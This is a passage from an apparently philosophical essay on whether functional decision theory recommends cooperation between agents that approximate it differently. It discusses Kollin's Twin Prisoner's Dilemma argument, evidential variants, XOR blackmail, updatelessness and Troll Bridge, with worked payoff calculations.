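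Averaging over roles can also require one agent to accept a loss. If the repair were worth only $15 to the truck owner, helping in either role would average $42.50, less than the $45 from helping only as truck owner. Under the better policy, the truck owner would pay $10 and get nothing in return. Two copies who started out unsure of their roles might accept that as a fair gamble, but FDT's equation gives two strangers who have had their roles all their lives no reason to act as if they had taken it.

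## Do agents that approximate the theory differently still influence each other?

No real agent can run FDT as written, so each must use an approximation that takes less computation. Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) that this undoes the case for cooperation. If two agents both try to follow FDT but approximate it differently, he says, neither one's choice affects the other's, and both defect.

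His argument concerns the causal variant of FDT, in which the agent intervenes on her decision node. He thinks the evidential variant, in which she conditions on the node's output, can escape it. (He states the argument for updateless decision theory, a close relative whose agents choose whole policies, and applies it to FDT as well.)

### From one node to two

Suppose first that Joan and Peter are ideal agents in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Kollin's graph has one node at the top for the ideal theory, which he treats as an enormous table with an action for every situation. Arrows run from this node to Joan's act and to Peter's. When Joan sets this node, she sets both acts, so she cooperates.

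Now suppose both have limited computing power. Joan can't average over every possible outcome, so she simulates a thousand at random and averages those (Monte Carlo sampling). Peter has a faster computer but a cruder model of the world, and he uses rules of thumb where planning is too hard. Both are trying to do what the ideal theory recommends. But their procedures would fill in the table differently in at least some places, so they are different functions, and Kollin gives each its own node.

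The new graph has three levels. The ideal theory is at the top, with one arrow down to Joan's approximation and another to Peter's. Each agent's act is below the approximation that agent runs. No arrow crosses from Joan's side to Peter's.

Joan's decision function is now her approximation, so she sets that node. This intervention cuts the arrow into the node from above and changes only what lies below it. Joan's act therefore changes, but the ideal theory, Peter's approximation and Peter's act do not. Defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever Peter does, so she defects. Peter reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

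The argument depends mostly on the claim that different approximations need different nodes. FDT's formula supports this claim because it labels the decision node with a particular world-model, graph and set of observations. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* interprets the formula the same way and applies the point to games where the players have different roles.

The arrows from the ideal theory to the approximations are more doubtful. Kollin thinks of an approximation as a degraded version of the ideal theory, made for example by adding random noise to its recommendations, but he admits that he has no great argument for this picture. His own rough account of logical causation even counts against it. On that account, one statement logically causes another if we prove the first earlier and use it to prove the second. But we would prove what Joan's sampler outputs by running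 it, not by first working out what the ideal theory recommends, since she can't compute that.

The agents' common source may therefore be the rules of the game and their shared evidence, rather than the ideal theory. Redrawing the graph this way doesn't restore cooperation, because it still has no path from Joan's approximation to Peter's.

Kollin compares FDT's position to an odd way of defending CDT. Suppose an agent counts any perfect physical copy of herself as herself. Two perfect copies in separate rooms who follow CDT would then cooperate, because each would count whatever she does as happening in both rooms. But if the rooms are slightly different colours, the copies are no longer perfect and cooperation breaks down. Kollin doesn't think such fragile cooperation counts in CDT's favour, and he thinks FDT's cooperation between exact twins is fragile for the same reason. He grants that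 a description of an algorithm leaves out more detail than a physical description does, so agents should match somewhat more often under FDT.

Kollin also objects to a passage in *Cheating Death in Damascus* where an FDT agent expects her opponent to match her because the opponent runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. He finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough, a gap Soares and Levinstein had acknowledged.

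### Children and siblings

In a graph of this kind, intervening on a procedure affects its children (the nodes that take its output as an input) but not its siblings, which only share a source with it.

Suppose an engineer needs the circumference of a wheel 100 cm across. She uses 3.14 for π and gets 314 cm. A colleague uses 22/7 and gets 314.3 cm. A supplier takes the engineer's figure and adds 10% for waste, which makes 345.4 cm. If the engineer had rounded π to 3.2, she would have got 320 cm and the supplier 352 cm, but the colleague would still have got 314.3 cm. Only the supplier's answer depends on the engineer's, even though the colleague's is much closer to it.

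Kollin considers cases in which one approximation is derived from another. Suppose Peter built his procedure by modifying Joan's. If the only arrow runs from her general method to his, her decision in this game doesn't affect him, because it isn't on the path between the two methods. If Peter's procedure instead takes Joan's recommendation for this game and adds noise, an arrow runs from her decision to his, and she can make his cooperation likely by cooperating.

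This influence runs in only one direction. Peter could change his own output without changing Joan's, so if he stopped copying her and asked which act would be best for him, he would defect. Kollin also counts a predictor as a child if it models the agent's own approximation, so he thinks FDT may still recommend one-boxing against such a predictor.

### Agreement without influence

Siblings can still agree very often. Suppose that Joan and Peter each estimate how much better cooperating is than defecting, according to the ideal theory, and cooperate if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true figure plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, as Kollin assumes when he says that the approximations are independent given the ideal theory. How often Joan and Peter agree depends on how large the true gain is compared with the standard error,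 which measures the typical size of their errors:

| True gain, in standard errors | Chance that each cooperates | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 99.99994% |

Joan and Peter agree about 96% of the time when the true gain is two standard errors, and about 57% of the time when it is half a standard error. Changing Joan's choice would not change Peter's in either case. If an unusually large error leads her to defect when the true gain is two standard errors, Peter still cooperates 98% of the time. So p and q are both 0.98, and the degree of dependence is zero. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, her expected payoff is about $977,000 if she cooperates and about $978,000 if she defects.

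The last row of the table counts against the causal variant. As the agents improve, their agreement approaches 100%, but the degree of dependence stays at zero and each still has reason to defect. If they eliminate their errors entirely, both compute the ideal answer, so they share a node and the degree of dependence jumps to one. It is hard to believe that removing an error of one in several million should matter so much.

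Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid the jump by saying that small errors weaken the connection without eliminating it, which is true of their calculators. Suppose Joan and Peter complete exactly the same calculation, and a cosmic ray then reverses each agent's act 2% of the time. They again agree about 96% of the time, but the errors now come after the shared calculation. Peter cooperates 98% of the time if its output is "cooperate" and 2% of the time if its output is "defect", so the degree of dependence is 0.96.

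A record of past games could look the same in both cases, so Joan can't tell from the rate of agreement which case she is in. She has to know whether the errors arise within the calculations that produce the decisions or afterwards. Sampling errors arise within them. A limited agent also never completes the ideal calculation, so there is no finished answer for a later fault to corrupt. Kollin's suggestion to picture an approximation as the ideal recommendation plus noise therefore fits faulty calculators better than it fits his own agents.

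### What if they happen to use the same approximation?

Joan may not know which shortcuts Peter takes. Perhaps he takes the same ones, in which case her decision settles his as it would for exact twins. Let s be the probability that he does, and let c be the probability that he cooperates if he uses a different approximation. Then:

> p = s + (1 − s)c
>
> q = (1 − s)c

The degree of dependence, p − q, equals s. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, Joan should cooperate if s is above 0.001.

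Kollin accepts this reply in principle but thinks s will be too small, because there are very many ways to approximate a decision theory, probably infinitely many, and the slightest difference between two of them is enough to break the connection. He suspects that the passage about close approximations in *Cheating Death in Damascus* may rely on a similar reply, and he rejects it there too.

He doesn't work out how large s has to be, and the answer varies enormously with the stakes. With the textbook payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, cooperating pays when 3p > 1 + 4q, which comes to:

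> s > (1 + c) / (3 + c)

If agents with other approximations always defect (c = 0), s must be above one third. If they cooperate half the time, s must be above 43%, and if they always cooperate, s must be above one half.

The same calculation works for any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. In the terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses, each player gets the reward if both cooperate and the punishment if both defect. A player who defects alone gets the temptation payoff, and one who cooperates alone gets the sucker payoff. Cooperation pays when:

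> s > cost / (gain + cost)
>
> gain = reward − punishment
>
> cost = c × (temptation − reward) + (1 − c) × (punishment − sucker)

The gain is what Joan gets from a matching partner, and the cost is what she gives up, on average, against an agent whose choice doesn't depend on hers. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a gain of $999,000 and a cost of $1,000. If the gain were only ten times the cost, s would have to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

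s depends on the share of likely partners who use Joan's method, so it can be large even if there are infinitely many possible approximations. There are infinitely many ways to approximate a square root, but two people who press the square-root key may well be using the same one, because a few methods are very popular. If agents were spread evenly across methods, Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs would support cooperation with up to 999 methods, while the textbook payoffs would support it with at most two.

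However, the match must cover everything that affects the decision. If Joan and Peter run the same sampling program but draw different random samples, their errors are again independent. They match only if their programs also start the random-number generator from the same value, as two copies with the same factory setting might.

With the textbook payoffs, c also depends on how many agents accept the reply. Suppose that s is 40%. If agents with other approximations all defect, 40% is enough and Joan should cooperate. But those agents can make the same calculation about agents like themselves. If that leads them all to cooperate, the threshold rises to 50% and Joan should defect. She is indifferent only if a third of them cooperate. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, the threshold doesn't depend on what those agents do, because cooperating costs $1,000 whether the other agent cooperates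 or defects.

So Kollin is probably right about strangers who play for textbook stakes and each devise their own shortcuts. His argument is weaker when mutual cooperation is worth a thousand times what a player gives up by cooperating, because the chance that a partner uses the same widely distributed procedure could plausibly be one in a thousand.

### Solving the easy cases exactly

Even a limited agent can get some problems exactly right. Kollin credits Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting that agents might follow the ideal theory on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. A standard Prisoner's Dilemma might count as easy. The graph would then have a node for "the ideal theory on easy problems", with arrows to both Joan's act and Peter's. Both agents would be setting that node, and both would cooperate.

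Kollin answers that Joan and Peter could influence each other only if they drew the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. If they disagreed about even one problem, their tables for "easy problems" would be different tables and need different nodes. An agent with more computing power would presumably solve more problems exactly, so he expects their lines to differ. Each would also need to be fairly confident that the other had drawn the same line.

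FDT requires Joan and Peter to match only on this game, not on every other problem that either finds easy, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula has a node for the function's output on one set of inputs. Similarly, an eight-digit calculator and a twelve-digit one can handle different ranges of sums, but both compute 6288 + 1048 exactly, and by their standard both depend on the same fact.

Kollin does consider giving each situation its own node, but objects that situations may vary continuously and that limited agents don't perceive them in full detail. This is a better answer, because if Joan records the prize as $1,000,000 and Peter records it as "about a million", they may not be solving the same problem.

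He also points out that real decisions are messy, and that agents will almost never carry out the ideal theory exactly on the ones that matter. He considers whether agents could break a messy decision into simple parts, but thinks they would have to break it up in the same way. I think he is right, and I would add that a Prisoner's Dilemma is easy only if the players know what they are facing. Joan can quickly see what to do against an exact twin, but if Peter might be approximating, she has to work out how his procedure behaves, and that may be as hard as any problem she has. The suggestion therefore restores cooperation almost only in simple, fully specified games between agents who know that both will solve them exactly.

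### Shared conventions for approximating

Agents might also settle on the same shortcuts without discussing them. A Schelling point is an option that people converge on because it stands out. If there were one obvious way to approximate FDT, Joan and Peter might both use it.

Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it helps only the evidential variant. A rough convention would make the agents' choices more strongly correlated, which is all an evidential reasoner needs. The causal variant needs the two procedures to be identical, and he finds it implausible that a convention could be that precise. He adds that an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to follow a convention that suited weaker agents.

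I doubt that precision is the main obstacle. Two taxpayers who look up the same income in the same published table find exactly the same tax, and neither needs to understand how the government drew up the table. A coarse rule makes exact agreement easier, because small differences in the agents' beliefs no longer affect the result. For instance, the rule might tell agents to round every probability to the nearest tenth before calculating anything. Joan's estimate of 0.81 and Peter's of 0.79 would both become 0.8. (Estimates of 0.84 and 0.86 would still end up on different sides of a rounding boundary, so coarse rules reduce mismatches without abolishing them.)

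The loss of accuracy also matters less than Kollin suggests when the stakes are high. An agent who expects to gain $999,000 from a match can tolerate considerable imprecision elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that nothing makes the agents follow the convention. Suppose the rule yields "cooperate" and Joan has computing time left over. She can then ask whether following the rule is her best option. If her act depends on the answer, her decision function includes this further calculation as well as the rule, and Peter may run the calculation differently or not at all. The convention connects their choices only if it settles what both of them finally do. An agent might have wanted to commit herself to the rule beforehand if she could, but that is a reason to make commitments when possible, and FDT was supposed to make such commitments unnecessary.

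### Growing towards the ideal

The agents discussed so far start from the ideal theory and simplify it. Kollin notes that limited agents might instead start with a few basic principles of choice and refine them as they gain information and computing power, so that their behaviour comes closer to the ideal. He thinks this may be the more realistic picture for AI systems. In his example, two developers each choose starting principles for an AI system and release it into the world, where it grows more capable and perhaps modifies itself. Much later, the two systems meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

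On this picture, the two decision procedures needn't derive from the ideal theory. The developers may have chosen slightly different principles, and accidents along the way may have made the systems differ more. Kollin concedes that the correlation between them could be too weak for cooperation even under the evidential variant. But he denies that this helps the causal variant, because it is even less clear that one system's decision would affect the other's. He also allows that the systems might converge strongly, which could make the correlation high.

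His answer holds, and we can put it more strongly. Convergence is a reason to expect two systems to agree. If both get better at finding the correct choice, their errors shrink and they move down the rows of the earlier table, but they gain no influence over each other. They gain influence only if they converge completely on at least some problems, so that both compute the same answer to the same question. The objection is then the same as the suggestion about easy cases.

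The probability s could, however, be quite high for two systems with a common history. If both developers started from the same program and changed only parts that this decision doesn't use, the systems would still share a decision procedure.

### Reasoning as if one were the ideal agent

Lukas Finnveden suggested to Kollin that a limited agent could use what she knows about the ideal theory. Joan can't compute most of its recommendations, but she knows that Peter's approximation descends from it on Kollin's graph. So she could put herself in the position of an ideal agent and ask what would follow if the ideal theory recommended cooperating or defecting. Peter would probably do whatever it recommended, and the more accurate his approximation, the stronger this connection. If Joan and Peter both reason this way, they both cooperate.

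Kollin calls this approach "hacky" and asks whether the influence is real. Joan's act comes from her approximation, not from the ideal theory. If she has no actual effect on Peter, she is only pretending to have one, and it is unclear why she shouldn't defect.

Kollin then supposes that there could be a real effect, and considers what happens if only Joan reasons this way. She imagines herself as an ideal agent and expects her cooperation to lead Peter to cooperate too. But Peter is an ordinary approximator who sees no connection between his choice and hers, so he defects. Kollin concludes that they are no longer in the same situation, because Joan is asking what an ideal agent should do against an approximator, and Peter's choice does not depend on the answer.

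If both reason as Joan does, Kollin expects them to defect as well, for a reason he again credits to Finnveden. Joan imagines that she is an ideal agent facing Peter. She knows that Peter also imagines himself to be an ideal agent, and she thinks he believes he is playing against another one. Since two ideal agents would cooperate, she concludes that Peter will cooperate whatever she does, so she defects. Peter reasons the same way about her, and both end up with $1,000.

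This conclusion depends on what Joan imagines Peter believes about her. If he believes that she is an ideal agent, then his choice follows from what ideal agents do against each other, and she can exploit him. But Peter knows that she is a limited agent who reasons just as he does. Both are trying to work out what an ideal agent would do against a limited agent of this kind, so both would probably cooperate if the ideal answer were "cooperate" and defect if it were "defect". An ideal agent would see this and choose "cooperate", so mutual defection doesn't follow.

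Kollin notes a related fix, in which the agents choose a policy before each considers whether she is the ideal agent or the approximator. He doubts that they would want to do this, since both would have to do it and each might have to leave some of her computing power unused.

His original doubt still applies after the correction. Suppose that the ideal answer is "cooperate" and that Joan has correctly worked this out. Peter's act depends on the ideal answer and on his own errors, and Joan's act affects neither. By the causal variant's own standard, she would now gain by defecting. Agents who reason as if they were ideal could do very well together, and someone designing a group of agents might want them to reason that way. But it doesn't follow from the causal variant that an agent who already knows she is an approximator should do so.

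### Where does the decision node belong?

The only comment on Kollin's post objects that he takes the supposed rules of logical nodes too seriously. According to the commenter, we add such nodes to a causal model to get a practical picture of what happens when we make decisions. Different agents may reasonably use different models, depending on what they care about, and the history of an agent's software does not determine which model is correct. On this view, Joan could draw a single node for herself and Peter if they were similar enough for her purposes.

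The commenter is right that FDT doesn't specify the graph, and Kollin has no independent argument that his is the correct one. But a practical model can still make bad predictions. In the example with independent errors and a true gain of two standard errors, a model with a single node for both agents predicts that Joan and Peter always agree, which is correct in about 96% of games. But when Joan defects, the model predicts that Peter does too, and he actually cooperates in 98% of those games. The model is therefore badly wrong about what would happen if Joan defected, which is what she needs to know.

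A single node works better where the agents share a definite step of reasoning. Kollin's argument could be such a step. Suppose Joan and Peter sample outcomes differently, but both would decide by reading his argument and checking whether it is valid. If both conclude, "Our approximations differ, so I should defect", then the same reasoning produced both defections, and their differences in sampling did not affect the result. Joan could treat the conclusion of this shared reasoning as the thing she is deciding, which would give her a reason to conclude "cooperate" instead.

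This works only if the shared reasoning determines what each of them does. If Joan can privately reconsider after reaching the shared conclusion, her final choice is again separate from Peter's, as it was with the conventions. Whether two limited agents influence each other, in the causal variant's sense, therefore depends more on whether a common part of their procedures determines their final decisions than on how similar the procedures are overall.

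Pragmatic FDT might seem to avoid these difficulties because it lets a match cover only some inputs. Two different approximations could then count as matching if they gave the same outputs on the inputs that mattered.

But Joan and Peter would do well on its test of changing the inputs even if their errors were independent. Both would cooperate more often if the gain from cooperating rose, and both would usually defect if it became negative. They would pass because both respond to the payoffs, which doesn't show that Peter's choice depends on Joan's. To check that, we would have to keep the game the same and change something in Joan's procedure, such as the random sample she draws. This would sometimes change her choice, but not Peter's.

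We can't run the same check on exact twins, because they would no longer be twins if we changed only one's procedure. Changing both would show only that identical procedures give identical results, which Lewis could accept and still defect.

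## Does treating one's own choice as evidence restore cooperation?

Kollin's remedy in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* is to keep the decision node but change what the agent does with it. Instead of setting the node, Joan supposes that she has learned its value and revises all her beliefs to fit, including her beliefs about what lies above it. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule in a footnote, roughly as follows:

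> FDT(P, x) = the action a that maximises E( V | "FDT(P, x)" = a )

The do operator has gone, and so has the graph G, because conditioning needs only probabilities.

Kollin calls two statements logically correlated if learning one gives some evidence about the other, for instance because they have a common cause. Suppose someone who has forgotten the value of π hears that the engineer got 314 cm for the circumference of her wheel. He will expect her colleague's answer to be close to 314 cm, even though a slip in the engineer's arithmetic wouldn't affect her colleague's. On Kollin's graph, Joan's approximation and Peter's both descend from the ideal theory. If Joan's outputs "cooperate", that is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and so that Peter's will output "cooperate" too.

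Abram Demski gives a more general argument for conditioning in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He claims that he can make a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against any agent whose expectations about what would happen if she took an action differ from her expectations conditional on taking it. He concludes that EDT gives the correct hypotheticals. But a bet on what follows from an act can lose the agent money only if she might perform that act. The argument therefore has little force for acts she will almost certainly never perform, and some of the evidential variant's worst problems involve such acts.

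### How accurate must the approximations be?

The figures in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose Joan and Peter each have a 90% chance of doing what the ideal theory recommends, and their errors are independent given that recommendation. Joan doesn't know what the theory recommends, and gives "cooperate" and "defect" a 50% chance each.

If Joan cooperates, it is 90% likely that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Peter then cooperates with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't:

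> p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
>
> q = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

With the textbook payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3p, or 2.46, and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, or 1.72, so Joan cooperates. In the causal variant, p and q would both be 0.5, so cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

If each agent is only 80% accurate, p falls to 0.68 and q rises to 0.32. Cooperating is then worth 2.04 and defecting 2.28, so Joan defects. The two options are equally good when accuracy is about 83%. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, they are equally good at only about 52%.

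In this example, the degree of dependence rises smoothly, from 0.36 at an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.64 at 0.9 and 1 at perfect accuracy, whereas in the causal variant it stayed at zero until the agents became perfect and then jumped to one. So Kollin is right that correlational reasoning isn't brittle in the way that logical causation is. The correlation can still be weak, however, because the evidence weakens at both steps, from Joan to the ideal theory and from the ideal theory to Peter.

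Agents also have to notice the correlation before they can use it. Kollin points out that working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and that an agent who counts only causal effects will usually act much as EDT advises. So an agent with little computing power may try to follow the evidential variant and end up behaving like the causal one. Two such agents could both defect even though they are highly correlated.

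### What if Joan knows what the ideal theory recommends?

Keep the accuracy at 0.9, but suppose that Joan is already 99% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. If she now defects, she has probably made a mistake. The chance that the ideal theory says "cooperate" and she errs is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, while the chance that it says "defect" and she follows it is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. A mistake is eleven times as likely, so her defection says little about Peter. Here are all the cases so far, and one in which she is certain:

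| Chance that the ideal says "cooperate" | Accuracy | p | q | With payoffs 3, 5, 1, 0 | With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Defect | Defect |

In the last row, Joan knows the ideal recommendation for certain, which screens off her choice from Peter's, so neither choice is evidence about the other. Yet at an accuracy of 0.9 the two agents make the same choice 82% of the time in every row, so Joan can't work out how much her choice reveals about Peter's from how often they agree.

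The evidential variant therefore restores cooperation only between agents who are unsure what the ideal theory recommends. With an accuracy of 0.9 and the textbook payoffs, Joan cooperates if she thinks the chance that the theory recommends cooperating is between about 9% and 85%. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, she continues to cooperate until the chance that it recommends defecting falls below about one in 7,000. Joan could thus lose her reason to cooperate by proving that an ideal agent would cooperate, which is an awkward result for agents who are supposed to improve by thinking more.

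Watching her own reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the ideal theory's answer is "cooperate", and she sees her approximation produce "cooperate" before she chooses. She is now 90% confident that the ideal answer is "cooperate", so she expects Peter to cooperate with probability 0.82. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what Peter will do, so p and q are both 0.82 and she should defect.

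Philosophers call this line of thought the tickle defence, because the agent notices the urge, or "tickle", that carries the evidence. They use it mainly to explain why an EDT agent may still smoke. Kollin thinks it often applies in problems like Newcomb's, so EDT and CDT agree more often than one might expect. Joan can resist the defence if her last step is correlated with Peter's. Peter, too, may have read off a result and be asking himself whether to act on it, and then her answer is evidence about his.

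An agent who has learned one person's choice may still have a reason to cooperate. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, but first learns whether that person has paid. To start the process, one randomly chosen person gets a made-up report. Carol sits on Alice's right, and Alice has already learned what Carol did, so she has little influence left over Carol. But only Bob, on her left, can send Alice money, and she hasn't learned his choice. She should pay if doing so raises the chance that Bob pays by more than 10 percentage points.

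### XOR blackmail

An agent who treats her choice as evidence about the ideal theory may also treat it as evidence about whether her house has termites. This happens in XOR blackmail, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein (2015), who argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that neither of the standard decision theories describes an ideal worth approximating. In this case, a homeowner gets a letter about termites only if she has termites or will pay, but not both, which is what "XOR" means.

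Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, which cost $1,000,000. An infallible predictor produces these results:

| Homeowner's policy | No termites (90%) | Termites (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

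Refusing is better by $900. But an EDT agent who has received the letter compares only the two cases in which a letter comes, so she pays. The only effect of being disposed to pay is that she gets letters when her house is sound.

The tickle defence does not help the EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she already knows that she will pay. A predictor who knows that she follows EDT can therefore reliably make money from her.

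One defence, from Treutlein's (2017) *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, is that when someone simulates us to predict what we will do, we can't tell whether we are in the simulation, because the simulation would not serve its purpose if we could. So a homeowner reading the letter may be a simulated one, and the predictor shows the simulated homeowner the letter whether or not the house has termites. Treutlein says that this makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she no longer takes her position in the story for granted.

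How much this helps depends on how she counts readers. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation, and the simulated homeowner cares about the real house. Somebody then reads a letter whether or not there are termites, so the homeowner could treat reading one as no evidence about them. She would leave the probability of termites at 10% and refuse. But she could instead weight each possibility by the number of readers it contains. If she is a payer, a sound house comes with two readers and an infested one with only the simulated reader, so the probability of termites is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%. If she is a refuser, the reader counts are reversed and the probability is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Paying is then evidence of a sound house again, so she pays.

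*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) makes a similar charge without an exotic predictor. In its example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later flash is also red, and then the kidnappers erase his memory of the round. He knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

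John now sees a red flash. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he is 90% sure of torture. If he is someone who pays, torture is still 90% likely if the flashes are red and red, but only 50% likely if they are green and red, so his overall estimate of torture is below 90%. An EDT agent pays the dollar for this better news, although the coin has already landed. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT's fault is managing the news, and that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to involve this fault, since FDT also recommends one-boxing.

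Their argument also depends on a disputed way of counting. Some philosophers hold that John learns only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that, on this view, paying doesn't make torture any less likely by John's estimate, and the case against EDT fails. But they note that the view has peculiar consequences of its own. For example, if every sequence were certain to include both a red and a green flash, John would learn nothing from the colours, even if red were much more common after tails.

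### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

An updateless agent chooses a policy for responding to what she sees, using her prior beliefs without revising them. She compares whole rows of the termite table instead of two cells, so she refuses to pay. She also keeps John's dollar because, before any light flashes, the chance of torture is 50% under either policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares's evidential rule is already updateless, at least on a literal reading, because x only determines which node the agent conditions on. The version Kollin defends is also updateless. So XOR blackmail is an objection to ordinary EDT and to any evidential variant that also conditions on the letter, but not to these two versions.

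Some correlations can still mislead them, though. Suppose the homeowner's prior is that termites infest 10% of payers' houses and 10.1% of refusers', perhaps because stubborn people neglect their woodwork. Her expected loss is then $101,000 if she refuses and $100,900 if she pays, so she pays. Updatelessness removes the correlation that the letter creates, but not one already in her prior. An agent following the causal variant ignores both correlations.

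It could also protect cooperation from screening off. If Joan decides from the beliefs she had before she worked out the ideal recommendation, she still uses p = 0.82 and q = 0.18 after she has worked it out. This requires her to set aside a mathematical fact she has proved, not just a letter she has read. It also leaves open how far back she should go. If she goes back too far, she may not yet have worked out that Peter's procedure resembles hers. Kollin still lists "no screening off" among the conditions for cooperation.

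An ordinary EDT agent can have reason to become updateless. Before any predictor has examined her, she would commit to refusing blackmail, because that saves an expected $900. Cooperation with another agent is different. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each build a successor, and that the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Neither side can observe or predict the other. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to build an updateless evidential agent or one that always defects. She also thinks her own choice of successor is no evidence about his side.

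If Alice builds an updateless agent, it cooperates because, by her prior, its choice almost certainly matches that of Bob's updateless agent, giving cooperation an expected gain of $4. But Alice expects to receive the same amount from Bob's side whatever she builds, so she saves $1 by building an agent that always defects. According to Finnveden, she would want her successor to benefit agents whose choices were correlated with her own when she built it, not agents whose choices are correlated with the successor's.

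*In defense of open minded udt* extends this to agents who are already updateless. Such an agent's later decision is separate from the one she made at the start, so it may be correlated with different facts, and her earlier self may not want her to act on those correlations. Nobody has proved that updateless agents would choose to remain updateless. An updateless evidential agent can avoid XOR blackmail and cooperate with Peter, but we can't assume that an evidential reasoner would become one.

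### Troll Bridge

The evidential variant also has trouble with acts the agent rarely performs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck her, which would leave her $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

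Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a logical version of this problem, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay on her side of a bridge and get 0, or cross it and get 10. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving her with −10, if she crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, her reason counts as dumb if Peano arithmetic (PA), the mathematical system she reasons in, is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of the problem, with a program instead of a troll. The program pays different amounts depending on whether PA is consistent.

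The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that much" and takes the act with the highest provable payoff. The argument needs Löb's theorem, which says that if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I cross, even though PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. I cross only if I have found a proof that crossing yields something better. So PA proves two different payoffs for the act I take.
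3. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.
6. Staying provably yields 0, so I stay.

Staying is reasonable for this agent, since she can't prove that PA is consistent and acts only on proofs. But she is certain that the bridge would have blown up, and that worries Demski. An agent who weighs probabilities should do better. If she thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 9.8.

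But Demski shows that an EDT agent also stays. She can't condition on an act she gives probability zero, so he adds a "chicken rule", which requires her to perform any act she is certain she won't perform. Otherwise, she takes the act with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if she crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose she can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Staying has the higher expected utility, so she must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. She would stay even if an explosion lowered her utility by only a millionth of a unit, because she is certain that the bridge would explode if she crossed.

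The agent doesn't have to know every logical truth, as long as she respects the proofs she finds. Demski says that one kind of learning agent could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the purely logical agent. If she crosses, she must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that her own system is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so she should not cross. Demski replies that her reasoning isn't obviously sound. A chess player who assumes she must be mad to consider a move will reject it before looking at what it leads to, and will then think the move is mad only because she never makes it.

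Demski also considers accepting that the problem is too hard and agents will remain vulnerable to it. In his later post, he calls Troll Bridge "real and concerning" but thinks there are ways out, and still favours EDT's hypotheticals. Kollin reports that the causal variant is usually thought to give the right answer here, but is unsure what lesson to draw.

The evidential variant connects Joan to Peter by the same kind of inference that stops the agent at the bridge, which is a problem even though trolls don't threaten ordinary cooperation. Each agent treats its output as evidence about something it doesn't control: the ideal theory for Joan, and the consistency of arithmetic for the agent at the bridge. Anyone who accepts Joan's inference but rejects the other needs a better reason than that it leads to cooperation. Kollin openly takes it as a starting point that a reasonable theory should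 cooperate with a similar opponent, and he claims only that people who want this robustly should prefer the evidential variant, other things being equal.

### Does believing in dependence make it real?

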